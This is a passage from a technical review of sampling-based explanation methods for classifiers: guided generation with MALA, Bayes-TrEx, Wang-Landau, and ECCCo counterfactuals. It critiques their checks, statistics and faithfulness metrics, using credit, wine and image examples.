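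Users can also add a term that keeps samples near a chosen input, or hold features such as age constant. The inputs often need some limit. In the invented credit model, more inquiries always raise the probability of "bad risk". Without a limit, *G* therefore stays close to zero over an infinite range, and the formula does not define a probability distribution.

For linear regression, Kıral and colleagues derive the distribution exactly. Here *G* averages the squared error over many plausible parameter values, which penalises inputs far from the training data. Their result implies that the prediction at the centre of the samples is only a fraction *V*/(*V* + *τ*) of the way from the average prediction to the target, where *V* is the variance of the model's predictions on the training data. If predicted concrete strengths average 35 megapascals with a variance of 100, and the user asks for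 60 with *τ* = 25, the samples centre on a predicted strength of 55.

### Langevin sampling

Most guidance functions are too complicated for an exact solution. Kıral and colleagues therefore use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which moves through the input space in small random steps:

1. From the current input *x*, propose *x*′ = *x* − *η*∇*G*(*x*) + √(2*ητ*) *ε*. The gradient term lowers *G*, *η* is the step size, and *ε* is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
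2. Compute the acceptance probability, min{1, *p*(*x*′)*q*(*x*|*x*′) / [*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*′|*x*)]}, where *q*(*x*′|*x*) is the density with which step 1 proposes *x*′ from *x*.
3. Move to *x*′ with this probability. Otherwise stay at *x* and count it again.
4. Repeat many times and discard the early inputs, called the burn-in, which still depend on the starting point.

Step 2 uses only the ratio of two values of *p*, so there is no need to compute the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

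In the example with *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, let *τ* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.05. The algorithm accepts a proposed move from 2 to 2.2 with probability 0.92. If it accepted every proposal, the samples would have a variance of 0.028 instead of the correct 0.025. The error is small here but grows with the step size.

The formula for *q* in the paper's appendix has the temperature where the step size should be. In this example, the printed formula would give a variance of 0.014. The code may use the correct formula, but anyone who implements the method from the paper needs to correct the printed one.

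For models built from decision trees, ∇*G* is zero almost everywhere, so the algorithm averages *G* over random points around *x* and uses the gradient of this smoother function in step 1. To save computation, Kıral and colleagues assume that this gradient is the same at *x* and *x*′. This makes the result approximate for tree models, although they write that the samples still converge to *p*. Convergence is only guaranteed if step 2 uses the true proposal density.

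### Earlier methods

Activation maximisation starts from a random image and repeatedly changes it to increase the activation of one unit in a network, such as the output for a class. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews the method. Without constraints, it tends to produce noise that the network gives a label such as "bell pepper", so researchers added penalties for noisy images and later searched over the compressed codes that a generator turns into images. Maximising a raw activation can also raise the activation of a competing class. Images made for "hartebeest" often strongly activate "impala", a similar antelope. Maximising the logarithm of the class probability avoids this, and is the same as minimising *G* for a fixed label.

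*Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2018) already sampled images from a Gibbs distribution, with a unit's activation in place of −*G*. Guided generation is new mainly in covering a wider range of questions.

The images that activate a unit most can also give a misleading picture of what it detects. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2020) generates images that keep a unit's activation within a chosen range. For a unit known to detect faces, activations between 170 and 200 gave mostly human faces, while activations between 260 and 300 gave furry dog faces. Someone who looked only at the strongest responses might have mistaken the unit for a dog detector.

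Bayes-TrEx, from Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, looks for inputs that are likely under a chosen data distribution and for which a classifier has a chosen confidence. For one class with target confidence *c*, it amounts to a Gibbs distribution with *τ* = 1 and

*G*(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *c*)²/(2*σ*²) − ln *p*data(*x*).

With the chosen value of *σ* = 0.05, missing the target confidence by 0.1 makes an input about seven times less probable. The last term explicitly rewards realism, so an evaluator can see where realism enters the calculation.

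The Wang-Landau algorithm, which comes from physics, can estimate how many of all possible inputs lead to each output. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides a classifier's logits into bins and keeps a running estimate of the logarithm of the number of inputs in each bin. The sampler favours bins with low estimates. After every step, it raises the estimate for the bin it is in. Once it has visited all bins about equally often, it halves the size of these increases and starts another round. Gradients help it find inputs in rarely visited bins.

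The methods differ in what their developers checked:

| Method | Behaviour of the samples | Sampler | Follow-up tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided generation | Disagreement rates and class probabilities | Three statistics | Recoloured photographs |
| Activation maximisation | Activation of the unit | Usually only a stable activation | Edited photographs, shuffled videos |
| Bayes-TrEx | Confidence against its target | None beyond a fixed number of steps | Scenes with an object removed |
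| Gradient-based Wang-Landau | Logit of each sample | Count of all possible small images | Left to future work |

### Whether the samples show the behaviour

Running the samples through the model is the easiest check because anyone can do it. Kıral and colleagues trained XGBoost and a logistic regression on the HELOC dataset, with accuracies of 71.8% and 70.5%. The two models agreed on 94.5% of the test cases but disagreed on 90.1% of the model-contrasting samples, which were generated to make them disagree.

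It is less clear whether the disagreements concern applicants who could exist. Compared with the test data, the generated samples tend to have fewer credit accounts in total, more accounts opened in the past 12 months, and more months since the newest account opened. An applicant whose newest account is two years old can't have opened any in the past year. The published plots show one feature at a time, so they don't show how many samples break this rule, but an evaluator could easily count them. Kıral and colleagues suggest that future work build constraints between features into the method.

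For a neural network on HELOC, 500 prediction-risky samples had an average probability of 0.525 for "bad risk", with a standard deviation of 0.017. They are close to the requested 0.5, but mostly above it. For parameter-sensitive samples, the paper compares feature distributions but does not report how often small parameter changes flip the prediction.

In the wine experiment, Kıral and colleagues trained a random forest (94.4% accurate) and a single decision tree (88.8% accurate) to identify which of three regions a wine comes from. They then asked for wines that the tree assigns to one region with certainty while the forest remains undecided. The tree was fully certain about all 50 generated wines, while the forest's average probabilities for the three regions were 0.31, 0.40 and 0.29.

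A decision tree's rules can be read directly, so here they provide a partial check on the explanation. They show that the tree assigned the region using colour intensity alone, so the other 12 features could vary in ways that made the forest uncertain. For example, the generated wines average 1,201 for proline, an amino acid, while real wines from that region average 520. Kıral and colleagues argue that because both models are accurate, such wines must lie outside the real data. That doesn't follow, since accurate models can still be uncertain about a few real wines.

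For regression, they compared a linear regression with a support vector regression on 535 house prices. The two models' predictions were similar for the test houses but visibly different for the generated ones, especially those with many bathrooms and storeys. The paper shows this in plots but gives no average difference. Their guidance function, *G* = exp(−(difference)²), is already 0.0001 at a difference of 3, so larger differences barely lower it, although the paper describes the samples as maximising the disagreement.

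The pattern may also have little to do with these two particular models. If the support vector regression used the common radial kernel, its predictions level off to a constant far from the training data, while a linear model's keep rising or falling, so almost any such pair would disagree about unusually large houses.

Booth and colleagues report how close each set of samples came to its target confidence. For handwritten digits meant to be classified as a 1 or a 7 with equal confidence, the model's average confidence was 0.49 for each. For computer-drawn scenes meant to be classified with full confidence as containing two blue spheres, it was 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some samples fell far short of the target.

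### Whether the sampler reached its target

Samples can all show the behaviour and yet cover only a small part of the distribution. A boundary between classes usually passes through many values of each feature. In the invented credit model, an applicant with six-year-old accounts, one inquiry and two new accounts is exactly on the boundary, and so is one with 33-year-old accounts, ten inquiries and eight new accounts. But nearly all the generated HELOC applicants near the decision boundary have an oldest account of about 400 months. Kıral and colleagues infer that the network is uncertain about long credit histories. The narrow peak could also mean that the sampler explored too little, and the paper gives no sampler statistics for this experiment.

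It does give some for two other experiments. Effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated samples. If the correlation between samples halves with each step, the ESS is a third of the number of samples. In the HELOC disagreement experiment, 6,000 retained samples had an ESS of about 3,780, which is plenty for a histogram.

R-hat compares several chains, which are separate runs of the sampler. Its square is roughly 1 plus the ratio of the variance of the chains' averages to the variance within a chain, so it is close to 1 when the chains agree. For the parameter-sensitive samples, R-hat averaged 1.0485 across features. Statisticians traditionally accepted values below 1.1, but many now want at most 1.01.

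The value of 1.0485 means that the averages of different chains typically lie about 0.3 standard deviations from their common mean. We would expect that much variation from chains of only ten or twenty independent draws, although each chain had 10,000 steps. The figure may include the burn-in, which would make it higher than it would be for the final samples alone. If the burn-in is excluded, small differences between the published feature distributions are unreliable.

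The kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) compares the samples with *p* itself. It relies on an identity: for any suitable function *φ* of one variable, the average of

*φ*′(*x*) + *φ*(*x*) · d ln *p*(*x*)/d*x*

is zero if the samples come from *p*. In the example with *τ* = 0.1, the derivative of ln *p* is −40(*x* − 2). Choosing *φ*(*x*) = *x* − 2 gives an average of 1 − 40 × variance when the mean is 2. This is zero for the correct variance of 0.025 and −0.11 for 0.028, the variance without the acceptance step. KSD searches a large family of such functions, defined by a kernel, for the one that gives the largest discrepancy.

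Kıral and colleagues report a KSD of 0.57 for the model-contrasting samples and 1.14 for the parameter-sensitive ones. These values aren't comparable because they were computed with different kernels. Without a threshold or a significance test, neither value shows whether the sampler succeeded. An evaluator could calibrate them by choosing a distribution that can be sampled exactly, such as the one in the linear regression case, and computing the KSD for exact samples and then for deliberately biased ones.

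All three statistics can miss a separate region that no chain has visited. If the forest's predictions are uncertain for two unrelated kinds of wine and every chain finds only the same one, the chains agree and the ESS can be high. KSD is barely affected either, because the derivative of ln *p* within one region doesn't depend on how much probability lies in the other. Starting chains from very different inputs makes this failure easier to detect.

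Earlier methods had weaker checks. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Langevin version of activation maximisation that omits the acceptance step and lets users set the strengths of the activation, realism and noise terms separately, so it isn't clear which distribution the images represent. Jiang and colleagues end the burn-in when the activation has become high and stable, which shows that the images activate the unit but not that they are varied. They do propose a test with a known answer, because the best image for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights when the squared size of the image is penalised. Booth and colleagues stop after 500 or 2,000 samples, numbers they chose based on experience and the computation required.

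Liu and colleagues checked their sampler most directly. They trained a network on black-and-white images of 5 × 5 pixels, of which there are only 2²⁵, or about 34 million. They ran the network on every one to get the true distribution of logits, and the sampler's estimate matched it almost exactly. This comparison is not possible for full-size digits. They do not prove that the combined algorithm converges, and their run on the larger network, ResNet-18, had not finished converging.

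### Testing a conclusion on real data

A reader who sees orange in every generated goldfish may suspect that ResNet50 relies on colour. Kıral and colleagues tested this by converting 50 real validation photographs per class to grey or swapping their colour channels. The table shows how many the network still classified correctly.

| Photographs | Goldfish | Snail | Cucumber | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
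| Original | 48 | 45 | 36 | 48 |
| Grey | 34 | 44 | 28 | 48 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 36 | 48 |
| Red and green swapped | 40 | 40 | 25 | 49 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 31 | 49 |

Colour clearly matters for goldfish, since the network recognised 14 fewer goldfish photographs in grey, but only one fewer snail photograph. It still recognised 34 of the grey goldfish, so it often doesn't need colour. Swapping green and blue turns orange into a pinkish red, yet the network recognised 46 of these goldfish, so a strong red channel seems to matter more than orange itself.

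This is good evidence because the photographs played no part in generating the samples. The zebra result shows that the network doesn't need the grass to be green. It doesn't show that the network relies on black and white, as Kıral and colleagues suggest, because none of the changes alters black or white. They didn't separately test the antenna-like curves in the snail images, which would require removing the antennae from real photographs.

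Goldfish are also an easy case, because most people would have guessed that colour matters. Preferred samples are more useful when they suggest something unexpected. Nguyen and colleagues describe a captioning network that was tested with the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". Images generated to fit the caption contained branches but no birds. When researchers removed the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still included one. Videos generated for another network looked like unrelated frames, and shuffling the frames of real videos left its top labels much the same.

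Booth and colleagues found a computer-drawn scene with no spheres that a classifier was 97.1% confident contained one. Removing a small red cylinder lowered the classifier's confidence to 0.1%. The test confirms that the cylinder caused the mistake in that scene, but it does not measure how common the mistake is.

The evidence for another of their conclusions is weaker. They compared two digit classifiers trained on house numbers, one of them adapted to handwritten digits. The adapted classifier was more accurate on real handwritten digits (71% against 61%) but less accurate on generated digits for which each was highly confident (72% against 80%). They take this as a sign that the adapted classifier is overconfident. But they labelled only 100 generated images per classifier, so a 95% interval for the eight-point difference runs from about −20 to +4 points. The comparison on generated digits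 also doesn't establish how the classifiers behave on real ones.

### What a decoder adds

For photographs, Kıral and colleagues run MALA on the compressed codes of an autoencoder called TAESD and decode the results into images. Their guidance function rewards the goldfish label, rewards images that the autoencoder can reconstruct well, and keeps each image close to a lower-resolution version. Only the label term involves ResNet50. The smooth patches and coherent layout come from the other two terms and the decoder, so they are not evidence about the network.

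Liu and colleagues used the Wang-Landau method to sample from all possible 28 × 28 images for a network that distinguishes zeros from ones with 97.8% accuracy. Most images had logits near −55, while real test digits lay between −20 and 12. The researchers inspected hundreds of images with the same logits as real digits and found no recognisable digit among them. A decoder trained on digits would have excluded nearly all of this noise, making the network appear to respond only to digit shapes.

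Both pictures are valid. A user who worries about strange inputs needs the noise, while one who wants to know how the network treats ordinary digits needs to restrict the samples to realistic images. The description of the question should include this choice because it changes the answer.

Changing the generator can reverse a conclusion about the same classifier. Booth and colleagues easily found ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, which produces blurry images, but rarely with a generative adversarial network, which produces sharper ones. Either the sharper generator was too hard to sample from, or the classifier was rarely uncertain about sharp images. To find out which, they trained a new classifier to be uncertain between each digit and the next. Sampling with the sharper generator then succeeded for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier was rarely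 uncertain about sharp images.

The experiment makes that explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. Every ordinary zero is ambiguous for the new classifier, so the sampler had a large region to find. For the original classifier, the ambiguous images may form a thin region that the sampler misses.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful generator makes it unclear whether a visual feature comes from the generator or the network. In one check they describe, the generator had learned from normal photographs, but the network was trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. The images generated for this network had the swapped colours, so the network can override at least the generator's usual colours. An evaluator could also run the sampler with *G* held constant, which removes the model's influence. If half of those images were orange too, orange in the goldfish samples would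 be much weaker evidence about the model.

The same control is useful for tables. In the HELOC disagreement experiment, the sampler varies an unrestricted number *z* for each feature, and an S-shaped function converts it to a feature value *x* between 0 and 1. Nearly all values of *z* correspond to an *x* very close to 0 or 1, so a sampler that spreads out evenly over *z* produces applicants with extreme feature values even if neither model prefers them. Multiplying *p* by *x*(1 − *x*) for each feature would correct this. The published description includes no such correction, so the conversion may have contributed to the unusual values in the samples.

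### Comparison with simpler searches

Kıral and colleagues don't compare guided generation with any other method. For the HELOC models, an obvious alternative is to look for real applicants on whom the models disagree. If the 5.5% disagreement rate on the test cases held for the whole dataset, there would be about 575 such applicants out of 10,459, all of them plausible. Another alternative is to generate random rows and keep those on which the models disagree, which needs neither gradients nor a temperature.

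Booth and colleagues compare their method, Bayes-TrEx, with a search of the test set. Only 12 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the test set were ambiguous, and they covered ten of the 45 possible pairs of digits, while Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38 pairs. The classifier also confidently disagreed with the label on 84 test images, but after relabelling them, Booth and colleagues judged that the label, not the prediction, was wrong in 60 cases. Real examples are thus sometimes too rare or too unreliably labelled for studying such cases. However, the generated digits are ambiguous partly because the generator produces blurry images.

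Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compare their images with those of an earlier Langevin method. For the three classes they tested, the average distance between images was 16% to 22% larger with their method. However, their algorithm maximises this same distance, measured with the same network, so a higher value was almost certain. The comparison also doesn't hold the activation range constant, since the earlier method can't control it.

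A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of model runs and count how many distinct regions of disagreement it finds, after discarding impossible inputs. This would take little computing time for the models that Kıral and colleagues studied, since their experiments all finished within minutes on a personal computer.

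## Whether a counterfactual reflects what the model has learned

A valid counterfactual, like a preferred sample, may look realistic because of a separate generator, or it may be noise fitted to the model's weights.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to alter an image of a handwritten nine so that a small network would classify it as a seven. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original. Schut, which greedily changes the most influential pixels, produced what looks like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, produced a much more convincing seven. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven, so they can't be ranked by validity. The REVISE image looks best,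 but its autoencoder had learned from the data what sevens look like, so it might have produced a good seven whatever the network had learned.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose testing whether a counterfactual is typical of the requested class as the model represents it. They call a counterfactual plausible if it is drawn from *p*(*x* | *y*′), the real distribution of inputs in the requested class *y*′, and faithful if it is drawn from *p*θ(*x* | *y*′), the distribution implied by a model with parameters θ. This definition of "faithful" is stricter than those used elsewhere. An adversarial image truthfully shows how the network responds to it, but it is unfaithful by this definition if it is atypical of the model's own distribution.

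### Reading a classifier's logits as an energy

A classifier gives probabilities for classes, not for inputs. To get a distribution over inputs, Altmeyer and colleagues borrow a definition from energy-based modelling. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the logit for class *i*, the joint probability of an input and a class is

*p*θ(*x*, *i*) = exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing by the total over all classes gives exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)), which is exactly how a network converts logits into class probabilities. The definition therefore agrees with every prediction the classifier makes.

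The energy *E*(*x*) is the negative logit of the requested class. It is the guidance function of a Gibbs distribution with a temperature of 1, so *p*θ(*x* | *y*′) is proportional to exp(−*E*(*x*)). Altmeyer and colleagues sample from this distribution using Langevin steps without an acceptance step.

Ordinary training doesn't require the logits to describe the data in this way. A joint energy model (JEM) is a classifier trained with an additional objective, which lowers the energy of real inputs and raises the energy of inputs the model generates.

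### Distance to the model's samples and to real data

Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the counterfactual *x*′ and *n* samples *x̂*ₖ from the model's distribution for the requested class:

unfaithfulness(*x*′) = (1/*n*) Σ dist(*x*′, *x̂*ₖ).

Implausibility is the same average over *m* real training examples *x*ₖ from that class:

implausibility(*x*′) = (1/*m*) Σ dist(*x*′, *x*ₖ).

Lower is better for both. The distance is the straight-line distance for tables and a measure of structural difference for images.

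Suppose the inputs are single numbers. The model's samples for the requested class are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, while the real examples are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2.

| Counterfactual | Distances to model samples | Unfaithfulness | Distances to real data | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.3 | 0.17 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.97 |

The two measures rank the counterfactuals in opposite orders because the model has put the class in the wrong place. If both are valid, a loan applicant would probably prefer the one at 1.0, which resembles people who repaid, but a developer would learn more from the one at 2.0, because it reveals the model's error. No counterfactual can score well on both measures unless the model's distribution is close to the real one.

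### The ECCCo search

ECCCo, short for energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals, looks for the *x*′ that minimises

loss(*x*′, *y*′) + *λ*₁ dist(*x*, *x*′) + *λ*₂ *E*(*x*′) + *λ*₃ Ω(*x*′).

The first two terms come from Wachter's method. The third lowers the energy, which means raising the logit of the requested class. The search needs no samples, because the energy of a sample doesn't depend on *x*′ and so drops out of the gradient.

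The last term penalises uncertain predictions. It uses conformal prediction, a way to turn a classifier's probabilities into sets of labels with a controlled error rate:

1. Set aside some labelled examples and compute 1 minus the probability of the correct label for each.
2. Find a threshold that, for instance, 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new input, list every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

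With a threshold of 0.7, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Two labels with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 are both on the list, but with 0.9 and 0.1 only the first is. Ω is how far the list's length exceeds a constant *κ*, which is 0 or 1. Altmeyer and colleagues use a smoothed length so that the search can follow its gradient.

A variant called ECCCo+ searches over the data's principal components (its main directions of variation) instead of the original features. In the experiments, every method ran until its gradient was close to zero, so differences in stopping rules don't affect the comparison. The paper has two misprints that matter to anyone implementing the sampler. The update formula uses the energy instead of its gradient, and the appendix omits the minus sign that turns a logit into an energy.

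### Results by dataset and model

Altmeyer and colleagues used three artificial datasets, three tabular datasets (California Housing, Give Me Some Credit and German Credit) and two image datasets (MNIST and Fashion MNIST). They treated California Housing as a classification task. The table gives unfaithfulness followed by implausibility for two of the tabular datasets, and includes only valid counterfactuals. Each model is an ensemble of five networks, trained either in the ordinary way or as JEMs.

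| Method | California, ordinary | California, JEM | Give Me Some Credit, ordinary | Give Me Some Credit, JEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69, 1.94 | 1.40, 0.69 | 3.84, 2.13 | 1.20, 0.78 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88, 1.20 | 1.28, 0.60 | 3.79, 1.81 | 1.01, 0.70 |
| REVISE | 3.96, 0.58 | 1.39, 0.59 | 4.09, 0.63 | 1.01, 0.63 |
| Schut | 4.00, 1.15 | 1.59, 1.10 | 4.04, 1.21 | 1.34, 1.21 |
| Wachter | 4.04, 1.13 | 1.71, 0.99 | 4.10, 0.95 | 1.31, 0.95 |

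A version of ECCCo has the lowest unfaithfulness in every column, though REVISE ties with ECCCo+ in the last. For the ordinary California ensemble, ECCCo lowers unfaithfulness by only 9% compared with Wachter's method but raises implausibility by 72%.

On each dataset, REVISE's implausibility is almost the same whichever way the ensemble was trained, as we would expect if the realism of its counterfactuals comes from the autoencoder. Between the same two ensembles, ECCCo's implausibility falls from 1.94 to 0.69 on California Housing and from 2.13 to 0.78 on Give Me Some Credit, so its counterfactuals evidently depend on something that differs between the models. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations of the data. The results on these two datasets fit that conclusion, but "if and only if" is too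 strong a claim to base on a pattern in averages.

The figures don't support their further claim that the conformal term plays an important role in faithfulness. Removing the term changes unfaithfulness by only 0.01 in each of the four columns, far less than its standard deviation between runs.

On MNIST, the methods have nearly the same unfaithfulness scores. For a simple network, ECCCo scores 0.243 and the others score between 0.246 and 0.248. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, all five score between 0.248 and 0.250. The differences are consistent between runs, but the study doesn't show whether a gap of 0.004 matters. ECCCo has the highest implausibility on both networks, at 0.420 and 0.387, compared with 0.301 for REVISE on each. Schut has the lowest implausibility on LeNet-5, at 0.289, but only about 1% of its counterfactuals there were valid.

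Altmeyer and colleagues report that, for LeNet-5 on Fashion MNIST, 93% of ECCCo's counterfactuals were valid, meaning they reached the requested class, compared with 20% for Wachter's method and 10% for REVISE.

REVISE had lower unfaithfulness than ECCCo in several settings. The table gives three of them, this time counting invalid counterfactuals too.

| Dataset and model | ECCCo, unfaithfulness | REVISE, unfaithfulness | ECCCo, validity | REVISE, validity |
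|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial), simple network | 0.71 | 0.64 | 100% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit, single JEM | 1.85 | 1.67 | 99% | 61% |
| German Credit, JEM ensemble | 3.72 | 3.41 | 95% | 39% |

REVISE's low validity weakens these wins, since many of its attempts never reached the requested class. The German Credit result is weak evidence for either method, because the models' accuracy on that dataset was only 51% to 58%.

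ECCCo's counterfactuals also require larger changes than those from Wachter's method. For the ordinary ensemble on Give Me Some Credit, the total absolute change averaged 4.41 for ECCCo, 1.20 for Wachter's method and 4.54 for REVISE. On that model, ECCCo would be of little use to an applicant looking for the easiest way to get a loan.

### Whether joint energy training makes counterfactuals more plausible

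If ECCCo describes what a model has learned, it should produce more plausible counterfactuals for models that represent the data better. Pezzali (2024) tested this in two experiments, using ECCCo without its conformal term. The study, *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?*, is a bachelor's thesis from Delft supervised by two of ECCCo's authors.

In the first experiment, Pezzali trained each JEM ten times from different random starting weights and correlated its generative loss with the implausibility of its counterfactuals. Generative loss is low when the model gives real data lower energy than its own samples, so the correlation should be positive if the hypothesis is right. The second experiment compared ordinary training with joint energy training on the same network design. The table gives the implausibility of valid counterfactuals.

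| Dataset and network | Correlation | Ordinary training | Joint energy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0.01 | 0.33 | 1.91 |
| Linearly Separable | 0.21 | 2.37 | 2.13 |
| Overlapping | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| MNIST, simple network | −0.25 | 16.50 | 19.17 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.51 | 17.07 | 17.53 |
| California Housing | −0.25 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| German Credit, larger network | −0.63 | 4.74 | 4.75 |
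| German Credit, smaller network | 0.01 | 4.90 | 4.72 |

Pezzali found no clear relationship in either experiment. None of the eight correlations is significant at the 5% level, which with ten models requires an absolute value above about 0.63. Joint energy training helped in some cases and hurt in others.

The thesis is a poor test of the hypothesis, as Pezzali largely acknowledges. Joint energy training is unstable, and Pezzali didn't have time to tune it or the penalties in the search. The simple MNIST network classified 81% of digits correctly after ordinary training but only 22% after joint energy training, and barely 3% of the counterfactuals for either version were valid. A network that classifies this poorly can't be used to judge the effects of good generative training. The results suggest that the large improvement Altmeyer and colleagues found on California Housing depends on careful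 training and tuning.

### Adding the same function to every logit

A more basic objection is that a classifier's predictions do not determine its energy. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same arbitrary function *g*(*x*) to every logit therefore leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the energy by −*g*(*x*).

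In the one-dimensional example, suppose the logit of the requested class is −10(*x* − 2)² and the other logit is lower by 4(*x* − 0.5). The model's distribution for the requested class is then normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.22, which fits the samples 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3. The probability of the requested class is 0.88 at *x* = 1 and 0.998 at *x* = 2.

Adding 30 − 20*x* to both logits leaves every class probability unchanged. The first logit becomes −10(*x* − 1)², so the distribution centres on 1 and the samples move to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3.

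| Counterfactual | Probability of the requested class | Unfaithfulness, original logits | Unfaithfulness, shifted logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 0.998 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The ranking reverses even though the two models make the same predictions. ECCCo's search also changes, because it includes the energy. Two banks whose models make identical decisions could therefore give the same applicant different advice.

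The invented credit model shows that this can happen without anyone tampering with the network. The model has one logit, *z*, for "bad risk", but to read it as an energy model, we need a logit for each class. We could use 0 for "good risk" and *z* for "bad risk", which makes all applicants equally typical of good risks. Or we could use −*z* for "good risk" and 0 for "bad risk", which gives the same predictions but makes applicants more typical of good risks as *z* falls.

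If models with the same class probabilities count as computing the same function, the unfaithfulness score therefore violates the counterpart of implementation invariance, an axiom for attributions.

#### What training does to the energy

One defence of the metric is that training may give the logits of real networks a meaningful form. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves suspect that ordinary training partly aligns the implied distribution with the data, which would explain why gradient heatmaps often look sensible. They tested how far the alignment can vary by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Of the three extra training objectives they used, score-matching pulls the implied distribution towards the data, anti-score-matching pushes it away, and the third penalises large gradients. They then generated images by raising the logit of a class and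 measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the class.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The network with the worst samples classifies real photographs better than the one trained with score-matching. The implied distribution can therefore vary greatly among classifiers of similar accuracy. Unlike the shifted models, however, these networks don't make identical predictions.

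Another test used each network's gradients to choose the pixels least relevant to the ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched network did this better than the ordinary network's own gradients. A good explanation of one network can therefore come from another network's logit gradients, which suggests that these gradients contain more information about the data than about the particular classifier.

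The ECCCo results show a similar gap. On Give Me Some Credit, the ordinary ensemble and the JEM ensemble predict about equally well, with accuracies of 75% and 74%, but they imply very different pictures of a good borrower. By the triangle inequality, REVISE's two scores imply that the average distance between a model's samples and the real data is at least 4.09 − 0.63 = 3.46 for the ordinary ensemble and at most 1.01 + 0.63 = 1.64 for the JEM ensemble.

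The objection is much weaker for a joint energy-based model (JEM), because its training is designed to shape the energy, which makes the implied distribution part of what the model has learned. An ordinary classifier's training loss doesn't change when the same function of the input is added to every logit, so its energy depends on incidental factors such as the starting weights and the optimiser. Low unfaithfulness therefore gives little information about how such a model classifies.

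The objection also applies to removal tests that use the logit as the score, because removing pixels lowers the logit by the same amount as it lowers the logarithm of the implied density. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy instead.

### Guidance from predicted probabilities

The fixed-label guidance function of Kıral and colleagues is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, so adding the same function to every logit does not change it. In the example above, both versions of the model would produce the same preferred samples.

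But this guidance does little to show which valid counterfactual is typical. At a temperature of 1, the input 2.0 is only 1.13 times as probable as 1.0, because the model is already fairly confident at both. The probability also keeps rising with *x*, so the distribution is undefined until someone limits the range. With limits of 0 and 3, the samples would spread over nearly everything above 0.5, and the average distance to them would mostly depend on how close each counterfactual is to the middle of that range. A classifier's probabilities contain no information about how common an input is. An evaluator who wants that information has to add a realism term, and can then state where it came from.

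Odd behaviour in the gradient can affect even this guidance. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid wave, *ε* sin(*mx*), to the loss changes its value by at most *ε* but can change its gradient by as much as *mε*. With *ε* = 0.01 and *m* = 10,000, the gradient changes by up to 100. At a temperature of 0.1, the same wave multiplies an input's weight by at most 1.11, so an exact sampler would draw almost the same inputs, but a sampler that follows gradients without an acceptance step might not.

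The shift also doesn't affect tests that run a counterfactual on a distilled copy, as long as evaluators train the copy on the model's probabilities. But these tests don't show whether the counterfactual is typical of its class.

### The sampler and the distance

Even for a JEM, the score depends on the quality of the samples. Altmeyer and colleagues take 500 steps for each sample, moving by the full gradient at each step and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the notation of the previous section, *η* = 1 and √(2*ητ*) = 0.01, which gives a temperature of 0.00005 instead of 1. At that temperature, lowering an input's logit by 0.001 makes it almost 500 million times less probable. The calculation is exact only for small steps, but it implies that the samples will gather at peaks of the distribution instead of covering it.

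The Circles results support this. Valid REVISE counterfactuals for the simple network are an average distance of 0.01 from the model's samples and 0.43 from the real data. The 0.01 figure means that the samples can't be more than about 0.03 apart on average. For the artificial datasets, the researchers also kept only the 25 lowest-energy samples out of 50, which narrows the set further.

On the real datasets, they drew only ten samples for each counterfactual, and they report that using more made no substantial difference. Averaging over thousands of counterfactuals removes much of the noise, but the score for a single applicant's counterfactual is less certain. They give no convergence statistics for the sampler.

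The average distance also doesn't match the definition of a faithful counterfactual as a draw from the model's distribution, because it gives the centre of that distribution a better score than a typical draw. If the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the centre has an average distance of 0.80 from the samples, while a draw has an average distance of 1.13.

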